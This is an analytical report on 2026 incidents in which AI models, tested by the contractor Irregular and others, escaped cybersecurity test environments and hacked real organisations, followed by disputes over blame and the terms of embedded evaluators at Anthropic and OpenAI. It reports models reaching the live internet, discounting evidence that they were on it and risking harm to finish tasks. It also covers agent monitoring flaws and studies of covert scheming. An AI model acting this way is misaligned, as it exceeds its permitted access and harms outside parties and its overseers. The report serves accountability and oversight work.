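### Who knew, and when the public found out

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500.

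That first search missed an incident. In August, while gathering transcripts (step-by-step records of runs) for METR to examine, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. It might not have found this incident if it hadn't been preparing its records for an outsider. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incidents as serious.

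| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| January | First known incident, with an early version of a Claude model |
| From April | Three more incidents with Claude models |
| May | Google's Gemini reaches the systems of three companies |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic starts its review, stops all cyber evaluations and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
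| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| By 6 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its account |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed their first incidents within six days of learning about them, while Google took about seven weeks. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the relevant developers in late July, though Anthropic says it was the one that told Irregular. Google confirmed its incidents only after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

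Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended and Gemini had stopped in each case before doing further damage, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That may be a reasonable view of the model's behaviour, but Google overlooked the people who rely on Irregular's evaluations. Whatever Gemini did next, they had reason to want to know that Irregular's tests had run under conditions that neither side intended.

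凤凰网科技's *美AI三巨头翻车牵出这家以色列小公司，它是谁、做错了什么？* (2026), a Chinese report of the CNBC story, quotes Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the data company Sapien. He thinks developers have no legal obligation to disclose results like those in these announcements, but do have an incentive to disclose some of them, because doing so puts a company in a better position with lawmakers and regulators. If he is right, developers will disclose more when they expect new laws.

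Irregular disclosed less than its clients did. On or before 7 August, Martin (2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*) asked the company whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". Irregular later said it had told all the affected developers in late July, so it presumably already knew about Google. It may have owed Google confidentiality. But in its written account, published about a month before Google confirmed that it was affected, Irregular said it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly. That was untrue unless Google did not count as a relevant customer.

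ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported in early August that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. This gave readers reason to suspect that Google was one of the companies affected, but not enough to conclude it, and the same suspicion applied to every other client, including any whose tests had gone well.

### Five accounts of whose fault it was

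In July Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It listed precautions either side could have taken, such as checking the internet connection beforehand and watching the runs as they happened. It also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) divides the blame differently, saying that the company's internal security was not a contributing factor because the incidents happened in a third party's environment. But it also says that Anthropic's security work that year had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The two statements are compatible only if internal security doesn't include checking a contractor's environment, and a reader could fairly ask who was responsible for checking it.

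By September, Anthropic was putting more of the blame on its models. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends), because Claude seemed to believe that everything it encountered was simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Some of the models had discounted strong evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. However, a developer can share the blame with a contractor for a bad test environment but not for the behaviour of a model it trained.

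OpenAI (2026) attributed its incident to a "testing-environment misconfiguration" at Irregular. It did not describe a misunderstanding or list anything it should have done itself, though it promised to review how it agrees on the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests. Meta said even less. *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) quotes the company's statement that it had learned of the matter from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective "once we have all the facts".

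Google treated the episode partly as good news about Gemini. In Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, says the company worked with its "training partner" on changes the partner had made to its testing. By her account, then, the repairs were made at Irregular. Google also said the model's behaviour was not misalignment, but that is Google's judgement of its own product, and Anthropic's change of mind shows how wrong such early judgements can be.

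Irregular accepted that it had made a mistake by naming a fictional target in one test without noticing that the name matched a real organisation's web address. It attributed this to "human oversight". But in The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, its chief executive, Dan Lahav, says the models made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. This seems to conflict with the company's written account, which says the matching-name incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour.

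As one remedy, Irregular plans a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions and agreeing them with the client. This suggests that nobody had written down clearly enough whether a given test should have internet access. If so, Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" is probably more accurate than OpenAI's "misconfiguration", and the developers share the fault.

### One issue or several incidents

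Irregular says that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue, which came from "a single evaluation scenario", and that they are "not materially separate incidents". Constantin accepts the first claim and explains why it matters. Four developers independently losing control of four models would raise questions about what the models can do, whereas one faulty test environment is a problem with managing a supplier.

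The claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The matching name explains only one of those three, along with OpenAI's incident and at least one of Google's. All of the incidents involved missing isolation, so "one underlying issue" fairly describes the cause, but "a single evaluation scenario" does not.

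Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, makes a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He says a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. He also notices that Irregular explains the matching name in three ways, saying that it overlooked the real address, that the address was too obscure to find, and that new addresses keep appearing after a test has been designed. One of the proposed remedies, rechecking names before each run, would directly deal with only the last of these.

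Woodward's most serious complaint is that an outside reader can't check anything in the account. Irregular doesn't give the total number of incidents, their dates, or who is responsible for the repairs. Its only figure is a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, which could mean two incidents or twenty because Irregular doesn't give the number of simulations. The Record contrasts this with a report by Britain's AI Security Institute on failures in its own tests that summer, which named the models, counted the incidents and gave the times when staff detected them.

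Some of the criticism is unfair. The Record says that Irregular did not state whether it had notified the affected third parties. Irregular wrote twice in its account that the "affected parties" had been told, though the phrase could refer to clients. Woodward also sees a contradiction between calling the disclosures one issue and calling internet access a factor in many incidents at several organisations, but the second statement could refer to other organisations' tests, including the Institute's.

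None of this shows whether the fault distorted the evaluation results. The accounts that Anthropic published in July, OpenAI in August and Irregular in mid-August cover the harm to outsiders but not test scores. A handful of stray runs among thousands would barely change an average score. But the fault went unnoticed for months, so other parts of the tests may also have gone unchecked.

### Where the blame landed

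Early coverage differed in which company it emphasized. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, names the developer and its model but not the contractor. On the same day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic said the hacks happened because Irregular had given the models internet access through a "misunderstanding". Anthropic had described a misunderstanding between the two companies, but the Inquirer's version seems to attribute it to Irregular alone.

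Irregular drew more attention after OpenAI and Meta also named it. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) presented the incidents as a problem for outside testers generally. ITPro wrongly reported that all the incidents revealed so far had involved Irregular's environment. The Hugging Face breach and the incidents at the AI Security Institute had nothing to do with Irregular, so for a while the contractor took some blame for failures at other organisations.

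The developers also drew criticism. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Maundrill that finding the same problem at three companies was either a stunt or a sign that "they weren't paying enough attention during testing". Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributed Google's incidents to human error in an outside firm's test, but TechSpot accused Google of keeping quiet for months in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). Google couldn't blame Irregular for that silence, because Google itself had decided not to speak.

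Lawmakers also focused on developers. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down or restrict their models, regardless of who tests them. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors, cited the recent breaches when he called for Congress to pass it within the year.

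Subcontracting seems to have done more to increase the number of parties blamed than to shift blame away from developers. It gave developers a partial excuse for the missing isolation, but also exposed them to criticism for not checking the contractor's work. This is consistent with the experiments in which mock jurors made a lead audit firm pay more when a separate firm had done the faulty work. But the evidence consists of news reports, comments from people in the industry and one bill. Nobody appears to have surveyed customers or investors about whom they blamed, and much of the expert comment came from people whose companies sell security products.

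Blame also spread because the developers shared a contractor. As an invented example, suppose four developers each use a different evaluator, and each evaluator has an independent 10% chance of a hidden fault in a given year. The chance that all four developers are affected in the same year is 0.01%. If they all use one evaluator with the same 10% chance, it is 10%. The average number of affected developers is 0.4 in both cases, but with a shared evaluator the failures happen together and look like an industry-wide crisis. For the same reason, four system cards that cite one evaluator are weaker evidence than four that cite different ones, since a single mistake could undermine all of them.

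### In-house tests failed too

The incidents do not show that contractors run tests less safely than developers do. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the Hugging Face breach began in its own evaluations. Anthropic's checks of its internal environments also found misconfigurations that its models had used, though none led to a breach of outside systems. A fair comparison would need the number of runs that developers and contractors each carried out and how many went wrong.

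Irregular was slower than the AI Security Institute to notice an incident. The Institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days into an evaluation, and its staff contained the activity within roughly an hour. The January incident in Irregular's environment went unnoticed for about seven months, but Anthropic had the transcripts of that test throughout and also missed it.

### Pauses, new conditions and clients who stayed

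Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and Irregular paused the ones it was running for OpenAI. By 31 August Anthropic had resumed outside evaluations under new conditions. It asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept them. Test environments must be closed to the internet by default, and the evaluator must verify this before each evaluation. Before the real test, the evaluator should have the model try to escape under close supervision to find any gaps. The instructions to the model must list the systems it may access, and a monitor must stop any run that goes beyond them.

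These conditions also apply to evaluators that had no part in the incidents, so Irregular's competitors must devote staff time and equipment to meeting them because of its mistake. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally, which makes the conditions fairer but doesn't reduce the burden on a firm of 35 people.

The new, stricter isolation rules could make tests safer but also lower an evaluator's chance of finding a danger. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A model tested offline may seem less capable than it would be in a criminal's hands. Anthropic will settle exceptions with evaluators case by case, depending on whether the evaluator can reliably stop a run that goes out of bounds.

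Irregular seems to have kept its main clients. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would keep working with it, and Google described working with it on the changes to its tests. Meta did not address the relationship in its statement.

A client's decision to keep working with Irregular is weak evidence that it still trusted the firm's work. Sundeep Bhimireddy, who leads AI at the start-up Von, told CNBC that Irregular is one of the few organisations able to do the most advanced security testing. A developer with a release date and two or three possible evaluators may keep one it has doubts about. While Irregular's audit was still under way, OpenAI announced that it was continuing the partnership, so its decision can't have depended on the audit's outcome. Irregular also already had close ties with Anthropic, having co-written a technical paper with the company.

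To get an independent view, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, another outside evaluator, to investigate the incidents in Irregular's environment. The investigation was initially set to last eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents occurred.

### Tracing past runs

A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, identifies a gap in contracts for AI evaluations. Most incident clauses cover only the client's own engagement, so an evaluator that discovers a fault while testing for one client may have no duty to tell another, even if the second client's tests ran in the same environment.

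The commentary proposes that evaluators keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the internet access the model actually had, the permitted targets and the safeguards in force. The contract would require the evaluator to notify every client whose runs were done in a faulty environment, no matter who found the fault. A client could also ask the evaluator to check whether the fault affected its past runs and report the result.

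Irregular notified OpenAI just two days after hearing from Anthropic, although no such terms were public. But OpenAI is a large client that had just had a serious breach of its own. A bank that bought a single evaluation a year earlier would have less influence. The commentary's main argument for these terms is that they would give small customers the direct answers that leading developers can usually get anyway.

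The commentary asks for a record of the access that was actually in effect, because at Irregular an entry reading "isolated from the internet" would only have repeated the mistake. Evaluators would also have to keep records for longer than they may be used to. Logs often expire, and an evaluator that deleted its logs after six months could not have investigated the January incident when Anthropic discovered it in August. The client would do well to keep its own copy, since an evaluator facing a lawsuit has a reason to find that nothing went wrong.

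Under these terms, only the client would learn of a fault. Google learned about its incidents in late July, but people who relied on evaluations of Gemini did not find out until September. To inform them sooner, a contract would also have to require the developer or the evaluator to announce any fault affecting a test whose results they had published.

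## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Irregular's staff worked outside the companies whose models they tested. In September 2026, two of those companies promised to bring other evaluators inside. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for outsiders to work in AI companies with about as much access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded the same day by pledging "employee-like access", as quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By late November both companies had signed agreements with evaluators, but OpenAI's gave the outsiders less freedom to look around and talk to staff.

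### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

1. The developer does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and never makes payment depend on the findings. The evaluator has full editorial control.
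2. The developer brings in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the developer's board without a filter. The developer may redact only to protect critical interests in areas such as intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety, and has a limited time to do so.
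4. The developer does not retaliate over unflattering findings, for example by suing. Evaluators can count on keeping their funding after such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and offices as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from data that belongs to customers and other third parties. They can talk candidly and one to one with relevant staff.

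The signatories want bodies with authority to standardise and enforce conditions like these. They cite AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations, as an example and name METR, SecureBio and the research lab Transluce as early adopters. People from all three also signed the letter in a personal capacity, so the letter is partly one side's opening position in a negotiation. But many of the other signatories are academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan.

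The conditions allow a developer to pay an evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The developer may also redact intellectual property, which at an AI company can include much of the evidence about risk.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The two sides then negotiated over who would control publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to two sources in a Reuters report in The Indian Express. But Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence".

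The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside more than one developer at a time. Such a ban would cause problems in a field with so few evaluators, since METR now has agreements with both companies. But the worry about secrets has some basis, because METR has reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

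Anthropic replied that Reuters's description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. Anthropic thereby conceded that the description fit its discussions with new evaluators. By 8 October, according to one person, it had become more flexible with some evaluators.

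A week later Anthropic announced three tiers of access, according to another Reuters report published by CNA. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact material, but they can publicly challenge the redactions.

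METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Its publication rights are similar to those of evaluators in the second tier, and six of its researchers have roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

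METR's terms come close to what the Forum's signatories wanted. The clearest gap is that METR is not allowed to see the models' architecture, which is Anthropic's own secret rather than a third party's. SecureBio's terms fall well short, because Anthropic must approve its reports and can therefore veto them. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. A developer can reasonably extend access as trust grows, but making publication depend on trust is harder to defend, because readers of a favourable first-tier report can't tell whether Anthropic has blocked an unfavourable one.

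Accenture fits the conditions worst. Anthropic named it as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work directly. The two companies are also commercial partners and run a joint business group under a deal announced in December 2025. The fee alone would be compatible with the Forum's first condition, but the joint business probably isn't. It creates the same problem as Arthur Andersen's consulting for Enron, because a harsh report could endanger Accenture's income from unrelated work.

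Faculty's arrangement with Anthropic has a problem with independence in appearance, even if Faculty's staff are entirely impartial, because an informed outsider has an obvious reason to doubt a business partner. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. When Anthropic announced the arrangement in September, it said it was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report.

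### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

In its largest published assessment of Anthropic so far, METR examined whether AI is speeding up the company's development of better AI. If it is, dangerous abilities could appear sooner than regulators or the company expect. METR's staff worked on this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. It also examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

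METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence is Anthropic's adaptation of an index by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests of a model's abilities into a single score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which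 would exaggerate its later progress, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved the current acceleration by increasing its training compute faster than before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Employees made much more dramatic estimates in informal Slack polls, saying the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

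Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its model Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because its access let it include newer models that Anthropic had not released.

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above two "plausible". The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out this doubt. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

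In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An outsider with only the public report could have suspected this but would have had little evidence for it.

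### A conclusion without most of its evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, say that Anthropic had made redactions and explain whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed evidence included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned readers that they would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

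Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk that concerned METR. The safety reason is legitimate, and the Forum's conditions allow redactions for public safety. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic from competition, and a reader can't tell how many of them Anthropic would have made for safety alone.

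The effect of withholding information depends on the stage at which the developer does it. METR may reach the wrong conclusion if Anthropic keeps data from it. If Anthropic instead shows METR the data and then removes it from the report, METR's conclusion is unaffected, but nobody else can find its mistakes. The November redactions removed information METR had already seen, so they did not by themselves make the main conclusion less accurate.

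Redactions make an evaluator's conclusion less convincing, even when the evaluator is honest. In an invented example, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that progress at a company has doubled, and an evaluator who has studied confidential evidence says it has. If evaluators get such questions right 80% of the time, the reader should now put the chance at 63%. If publishing the evidence let other experts correct most mistakes, so that the published answer was right 95% of the time, the same conclusion would raise the chance to 89%.

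METR's claim that Anthropic has sped up at all is fairly secure, because every version of the benchmark analysis showed a speedup. The factor of two is less secure, given the range from 1.1 to 2.9. The least secure claims are that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and that no major bottleneck will stop further progress over the next 12 months. METR itself was not confident about bottlenecks, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Further information from Anthropic could presumably have changed it again.

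A finding that Anthropic would have liked to suppress would also be good evidence of METR's independence, but it is unclear whether the factor of two is such a finding. That figure embarrassed a chief executive who had just called for the industry to slow down, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like rapid progress. METR's judgement that the public risk report understated the acceleration is better evidence, since no company benefits much from such a criticism.

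McCandlish says the November study was separate from the embedded evaluations that Anthropic had promised in September and began well before them. The terms also seem to have been different. UA.News reports that the newer agreement lets Anthropic have customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture removed. If these are the only categories, Anthropic could not have evidence removed merely because it would help competitors. METR's next report should show how narrow the categories are in practice.

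### Short visits to OpenAI

METR had worked inside OpenAI twice before the November agreements. For the first visit, a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. Under the terms described in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, who used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers could also read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff.

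METR and Redwood found several flaws and described them in a 61-page report for OpenAI. The public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers of the summary therefore had less to judge by than readers of METR's November assessment, where the gaps were at least marked. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

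The other job was investigating the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI first planned for two METR researchers and one from Redwood to spend two days on site, but they spent six days there over three visits. They noticed gaps in the records of what the agents had done, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set only on the last visit, so an investigation that ended after the planned two days would have relied on incomplete records.

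Six days was still very short for the amount of material, so the researchers had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed.

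### Three dismissals

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. He wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor how AI agents reason. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

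OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but did not say what else they had done.

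Outsiders can't settle this from the public statements. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish. But an employee whose job is to brief an evaluator needs to know what he may say, and by Korbak's account OpenAI never told him what he shouldn't have said. Even if OpenAI was justified, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators. The three researchers warned of this effect, but nobody has measured it. The Forum's fourth condition would not help, because it protects evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who talk to them.

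The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators, and six weeks later it chose four, including METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It presented them as support for its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary pledge that several developers signed in September. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

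Each assessor has its own task:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It can set its own priorities within that run, and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to work secretly against their developers, whether models have tried to, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
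- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on models after their main training.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training and help to debug them. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the task, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. This is far more access than most outside evaluators have had, and it should let METR search a real training run for problems that a test of the finished model would miss.

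The limits on contact with staff are stricter. Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else makes contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI first. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

For example, if an engineer told Apollo that staff had turned off a monitor for a week, Apollo would have to find records of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but presumably could not repeat what the engineer said. The rule has the legitimate aim of keeping rumours out of the report. But whenever Apollo needs confirmation, OpenAI learns in advance what Apollo is looking into, so an employee who wants to report something discreetly has little reason to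 use this route.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that employees help an evaluator find its blind spots. Internal messages could do the same, because an evaluator reading them could learn that staff had argued about a test result or ignored an alarm without knowing in advance to ask.

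Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. It also reports that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can ask OpenAI for statements about things they have learned informally. The claim about standards is only partly convincing, because AEF-1 and the Forum's conditions had existed for at least two months, although no regulator or industry body had adopted them as binding. Allowing assessors to make these requests softens the restrictions if OpenAI usually agrees to them.

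Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's agreement looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its work at OpenAI is closer to helping the developer than to checking it. Goodfire therefore probably shouldn't be counted among OpenAI's outside checks, which leaves three.

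The table compares the main terms with what the Forum's signatories asked for.

| | Forum's conditions | Anthropic | OpenAI, from November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Same as senior staff who do comparable work, apart from third parties' data | METR: close to that of risk assessment teams, without model architecture. SecureBio: a review of one chapter of a risk report | METR: one training run. Apollo: selected models, data and records |
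| Staff contact | Candid and one to one | METR: staff encouraged to share information as with colleagues | Apollo: approved staff, others only after involving OpenAI. Transluce: approved researchers |
| Payment | Allowed if it does not depend on the findings | METR: none, but free use of models. Accenture: Anthropic pays | METR: none, under its own policy |
| Publication | Evaluator has editorial control | METR: Anthropic has no veto. SecureBio: Anthropic must approve | Apollo: two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
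| Redaction | Only for critical interests, within a time limit | METR: narrow categories, and METR can dispute redactions in public | Apollo: confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's publication and redaction terms at OpenAI are in some ways better than SecureBio's at Anthropic. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unflattering. The companies differ most in evaluators' contact with staff. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, its work will end around mid-March 2027, and nobody will know until then how OpenAI handles a damaging finding.

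### Finding more and owing more

Embedded evaluators have found things that outsiders could not have, such as the difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for access may hesitate to use what it finds. METR and Redwood were unusually frank about this after the Hugging Face investigation. They stood by their findings but said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This worry influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

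They were not worried about their own income. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it access and free use of their models, according to its website. By August it had secured about $71 million in commitments over six months, so no developer could ruin it by withholding a fee. But it still needs developers to give it access. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Pooled funding, as in the plan described earlier, would remove this pressure only if the fund could also guarantee access.

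METR's record gives some reason for confidence. In May 2026 it reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed to be much evidence about the overall risk. Five months later Anthropic gave METR the widest access of any evaluator, so in this case criticism did not lead Anthropic to shut METR out. But this is one evaluator and one developer, and an evaluator that lost its access after a harsh report might not be able to say so in public.

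In the earlier worked example, the embedded evaluator found more dangers than the contractor and was equally likely to report them. Its reporting rate would have to fall from 90% to 60% before dependence cancelled the benefit of being close. Hiding four in ten of the dangers it found would be a serious failure, and there is no sign that METR or Redwood has done anything like it.

Their admission suggests a subtler problem that the example leaves out, which is that an evaluator can report every danger but describe some more gently than it would have as a stranger to the company. Readers may then do less about those dangers. Others would find the changes in tone and emphasis hard to notice, because the published report contains the same facts. The evaluator could partly remedy this by publishing its first draft of the conclusions alongside the final version, with the confidential parts removed.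 The Forum's second condition would also help, since readers could notice the softer account if two evaluators described the same problem very differently.

### Comparing evaluators with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the government inspectors who work permanently inside the largest banks. The main advantage of embedding inspectors, rather than sending them for short visits, is that they can follow a problem from the first internal warning to the repair and see whether staff behave differently when no review is due.

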